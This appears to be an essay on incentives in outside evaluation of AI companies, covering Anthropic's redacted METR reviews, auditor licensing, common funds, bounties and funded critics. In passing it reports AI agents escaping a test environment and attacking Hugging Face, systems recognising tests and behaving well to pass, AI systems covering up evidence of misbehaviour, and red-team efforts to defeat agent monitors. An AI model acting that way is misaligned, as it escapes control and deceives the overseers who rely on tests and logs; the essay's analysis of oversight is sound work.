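ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports how Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, explained the November redactions. He said that the details were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them might show other companies how to speed up, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

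A reader who sees only a report's redactions would struggle to tell whether the company is protecting trade secrets or using them as an excuse to hide bad findings. Suppose half of a company's findings are bad for it, and half of all findings, good or bad, contain trade secrets. If the company redacts only trade secrets, half of the redacted findings will be bad. If it also redacts every other bad finding, two-thirds will be bad and the other third harmless.

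It is also unclear which way Anthropic would have wanted to mislead. A company that makes solvents always wants them to look safe, but evidence of rapid AI progress might please people about to buy Anthropic's shares and worry regulators.

A reviewer who has seen the missing parts can resolve some of this. In November, METR had the right to say whether its findings depended on redacted information, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore don't have to guess whether the missing evidence mattered, but they still have to trust METR's interpretation of it. In METR's main benchmark analysis, scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable assumptions gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Brinsa. Readers can't tell from the published figures alone whether the acceleration was slight or dramatic. METR said that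 readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97.

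The public statement was true of the central estimate, unlike the false pollution readings that auditors in Gujarat reported just inside the legal limit. But it left out important uncertainty. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models in use in July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also said the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

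The October review was similar. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of its public report, Jurkovic and colleagues thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In both cases, an outsider who saw more became more worried about a specific issue, though not about the overall level of risk. This is a reason to expect an AI company's public report to be somewhat more favourable than its private one, but two cases from one company don't establish a pattern.

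The terms announced in October 2026 limit redactions to narrow categories. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture among them. Whether these terms would have kept more of the November evidence public depends on how broadly Anthropic interprets the categories, since an explanation of why its models are improving so fast could easily include details of their design.

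### When a company gains by sharing its measures

A company often knows better than its evaluator what is worth measuring. *Relying on the Metrics of Evaluated Agents* (2024), a theoretical paper by Serena Wang and colleagues, examines when the company will share this knowledge. They find that people whose work is being evaluated want to reveal measures that identify their hardest tasks and conceal those that identify their easiest.

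A made-up example shows why. Suppose a regulator pays an AI company to fix faults, and each fix is worth $100,000 to her. The cost of a fix is equally likely to be anything from zero to $100,000, and only the company knows the cost. The regulator names a price, and the company makes the fix if the price covers the cost. The table shows her best offers. The averages include faults that aren't fixed.

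| What the regulator can identify | Her offer | Company's average profit | Regulator's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $50,000 | $12,500 | $25,000 |
| Fixes that cost over $50,000 | $75,000 for those, $50,000 for the rest | $15,600 | $31,300 |
| Fixes that cost under $25,000 | $25,000 for those, $62,500 for the rest | $10,200 | $32,800 |

The company gains by helping her identify the hard fixes, because she then pays more for them and no less for the others. She would rather have help identifying the easy fixes, so that she could stop overpaying for them, but the company will only help her identify the hard ones.

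An AI company might be more eager to publish a measure showing how hard some attacks are to prevent than one showing which risks it could have easily removed. An evaluator who uses only the measures a company suggests will tend to miss the second kind.

Wang and colleagues also find that the person being evaluated may do best by sharing a measure with some noise added, and that this can leave both sides better off than sharing nothing. By the same logic, letting a company redact an evaluation can be worthwhile if the company would otherwise refuse to be evaluated. The comparison is loose, though, because the study's evidence comes from ride-hailing platforms, which set drivers' pay, while regulators don't normally pay AI companies for each fault they fix.

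### Licensed auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for auditors to choose their own measures instead of confirming the results of tests the company selected. It also calls for auditors to examine the whole company, including its security and internal use of AI, because a model can cause harm before its release.

They propose four levels of assurance. At the first, which they consider the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, their near-term goal for the most advanced companies, auditors use more confidential information and rely less on the company's statements. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception. Nobody yet knows how to do the audits that the third and fourth levels require.

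The levels would help readers judge how much of a report rests on soft information. METR's October review, for instance, relied entirely on a document that Anthropic had written. It was a useful check on the company's reasoning but a weak check on its facts. The levels would not make auditors honest, so Brundage and colleagues also recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, that people wait before moving between auditing and industry, and that a non-profit body audit the auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. Several of those who wrote the proposal work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, including METR, and would gain from more demand for audits, though that doesn't make the proposal wrong.

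Several American laws now refer to *independent verification organisations*, which are licensed expert bodies that check whether an AI system meets set criteria. Kalkar and colleagues summarise the position in October 2026:

| Law or bill | What it does |
|---|---|
| California SB 813 (enacted) | Lets organisations apply for official status, but doesn't require AI companies to use them |
| Connecticut HB 5222 (enacted) | Starts a voluntary pilot with up to five organisations |
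| Illinois SB 315 (enacted) | Requires large developers to have an annual audit from 2028, by auditors who are financially independent of them |
| FRONTIER AI Act (introduced in Congress) | Would require very large developers to have an assessment every six months |

Licensed evaluators have a reason to do good work, because a state can withdraw their licences if they don't. But if evaluation is voluntary, a company that expects a bad result can refuse to be evaluated. Outsiders might infer that it feared the result, but the company can always say that it was protecting trade secrets.

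Other details in these laws change the incentives. In Connecticut, a company that passes can use the result in its defence in civil cases. This gives companies a reason to volunteer, but also to look for a lenient evaluator. A federal discussion draft would protect evaluators from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. That might bring more people into a field that badly needs them, but it would also remove one of the few penalties for carelessly missing a fault.

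An audit matters more if somebody will act on it. In Gujarat, honest audits reduced pollution mainly at the factories that the regulator was prepared to punish. Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft bill from Anthropic under which the government would act only on a finding of imminent catastrophic risk, such as an attack that could kill 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. An accurate report of a lesser danger may therefore change little.

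### A common fund and random assignment

Kalkar and colleagues want to stop companies from choosing and paying their evaluators. The law would instead require AI companies to pay fees into a common fund. An administrator independent of both companies and evaluators would choose and pay the evaluator for each job. A protected reserve would pay for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block.

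The closest model for outside evaluators of AI companies is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of American listed companies and receives compulsory fees from those companies. Voluntary funding protects independence less well. For example, Meta set up an irrevocable trust, initially with $130 million over six years, to support the board that reviews its decisions about online content. Meta can't take the money back, but the board depends on Meta for further funding.

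A common fund would help most with commercial evaluators, who need the next contract. It would do less for METR, which takes no fees and mainly needs access. Kalkar and colleagues therefore also propose an arbitrator who could order a company to hand over evidence, and they would let an evaluator report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. If regulators treated such a report like a failed test, the company would in effect carry the burden of proof, and withholding evidence would no longer help it.

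The administrator in this proposal would match evaluators to jobs by expertise. It could instead choose at random among qualified evaluators, as in Gujarat, which would keep favouritism and lobbying out of the choice. Random assignment would work less well with few evaluators. If there were three, and every company had an audit twice a year, each evaluator would audit the same company about every 18 months on average. A lenient report would no longer win the evaluator more audits, but the company could still reward the evaluator with better access or a job.

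Like financial auditors, evaluators might need assignments that last for years so that they could get to know a company's systems. Kalkar and colleagues don't mention random assignment or a common fund for evaluators in their short summaries of the American laws and bills. As they describe it, the Illinois law requires the auditor to be financially independent but doesn't specify who would choose the auditor.

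### Rewards for faults

Software companies pay outsiders who report security flaws. thezvi mentions a group that used ChatGPT to help break into the Chrome browser and claimed a $250,000 bounty. Bounties work well for flaws like this because the finder can demonstrate the attack and the company can repeat it. The same is true of a prompt that reliably gets an AI system to explain how to make a weapon, and AI companies have offered bounties for such prompts too.

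Bounties must be much larger for rare, hidden faults, as in the earlier example of product testing. If a thorough investigation costs $100,000, one system in a hundred has a dangerous hidden aim, and the investigation finds it half the time, the bounty would have to be $20 million to cover the expected cost. A false claim of finding such an aim would also be hard to disprove.

Planted faults would help here, as they do with AI auditors. If a tenth of the systems contained one, a bounty of less than $2 million would be enough. Kalkar and colleagues similarly suggest testing evaluators' competence by mixing simulated cases into their ordinary work. The planted faults would have to resemble real ones, or investigators might become very good at finding them without getting better at finding other faults.

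Another weakness of bounties paid by the developer is that the developer decides what counts as a fault and may make the finder promise not to disclose it. The common fund could pay the bounties instead.

### A funded critic

A more radical proposal is to pay someone to argue against releasing a system. The developer already argues for release, so adding a critic would give each side an advocate, as in Dewatripont and Tirole's model. The critic would have a reason to ask for whatever the developer had left out, whereas a neutral evaluator who wanted future access might avoid asking.

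Kalkar and colleagues, by contrast, argue that no evaluator should begin with a preferred finding, because even an unconscious preference affects which evidence people look for and how they present it. Murrie's experiment with forensic psychologists supports their concern, but it also suggests that a critic could take its side seriously on a flat salary, without being paid for blocking releases.

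The cost argument for advocates is weak here, because most thorough searches for a catastrophic fault will probably find none. The better reason to have a critic is that it would look for what the developer hides. It would need the same access as the developer's own risk staff to do that. A regulator would learn nothing from the critic's objections without hard evidence, because the critic would object to every release.

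A developer might also disclose less if there is a critic and disclosure means giving up trade secrets. And a company with billions at stake could investigate questions that a critic with a few million dollars couldn't afford to.

The most basic difficulty is that two advocates need someone to decide between them, and a developer that makes its own release decisions is both advocate and judge. A critic could still persuade the developer's directors or the public, but the model's results depend on a decision-maker who doesn't already favour one side.

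Some recent exercises resemble the critic's job on a small scale. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. In October an employee of METR and another from Redwood Research, a fellow non-profit, did the same at OpenAI. According to METR, both exercises found new vulnerabilities. The testers had a side, because their job was to find weaknesses. But no neutral team searched the same systems for comparison, and neither exercise concerned whether to release a model.

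### Where better incentives don't help

Most of the economic models assume that an expert will do more work for more money, but this field is short of people. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that Barnes said METR was struggling to hire enough researchers despite the money it had raised. Larger fees might therefore mostly move the same evaluators between employers.

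The few qualified people also tend to know each other. According to work that Kalkar and colleagues cite, evaluators and company staff often share social circles and ideas about which risks matter. Two evaluators with the same background may miss the same faults, as two copies of one AI model might, even if neither has a financial reason to please the company.

Evaluators can be paid for accuracy only if the truth is eventually discovered, as sometimes happens with AI systems. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face for several days, and METR helped to investigate. But a dangerous tendency may go undiscovered if the model never has a chance to act on it. A second team can't always check a measurement by repeating it, either. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a system can make an audit misleading within days or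 weeks, so the second team would need the same version of the model and the surrounding software.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. An auditor can't verify a claim if nobody knows what evidence would confirm it. In her view, outside researchers need to see the evidence itself to develop those methods. If she is right, redactions make a report harder to check and also slow down work on better tests.

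The theory is least informative about systems that recognise tests. Unlike a solvent, an AI system might behave differently because it knows it is being tested. OpenAI found that its GPT-6.2 Astra model showed more signs of recognising evaluations than the previous version, according to the company's safety documentation, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In its August report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than it believes.

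Suppose one system in ten is dangerous, and a test catches 80 percent of dangerous systems that don't realise they are being tested. If none of them realise, a pass should lower the estimated risk from 10 percent to about 2 percent. If dangerous systems recognise the test 90 percent of the time and then behave well, the test catches only 8 percent of them, and a pass lowers the risk only to about 9 percent. A pass would look the same in both cases, and the evaluator could report it honestly.

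Evaluators can partly get around this by studying records of how a system behaves in ordinary use, where it is less likely to act as though it is being tested. The developer holds those records, so evaluators again need access. The records may also become less reliable. METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and said that developers should protect the tools that record what their systems do as carefully as their most critical security equipment.
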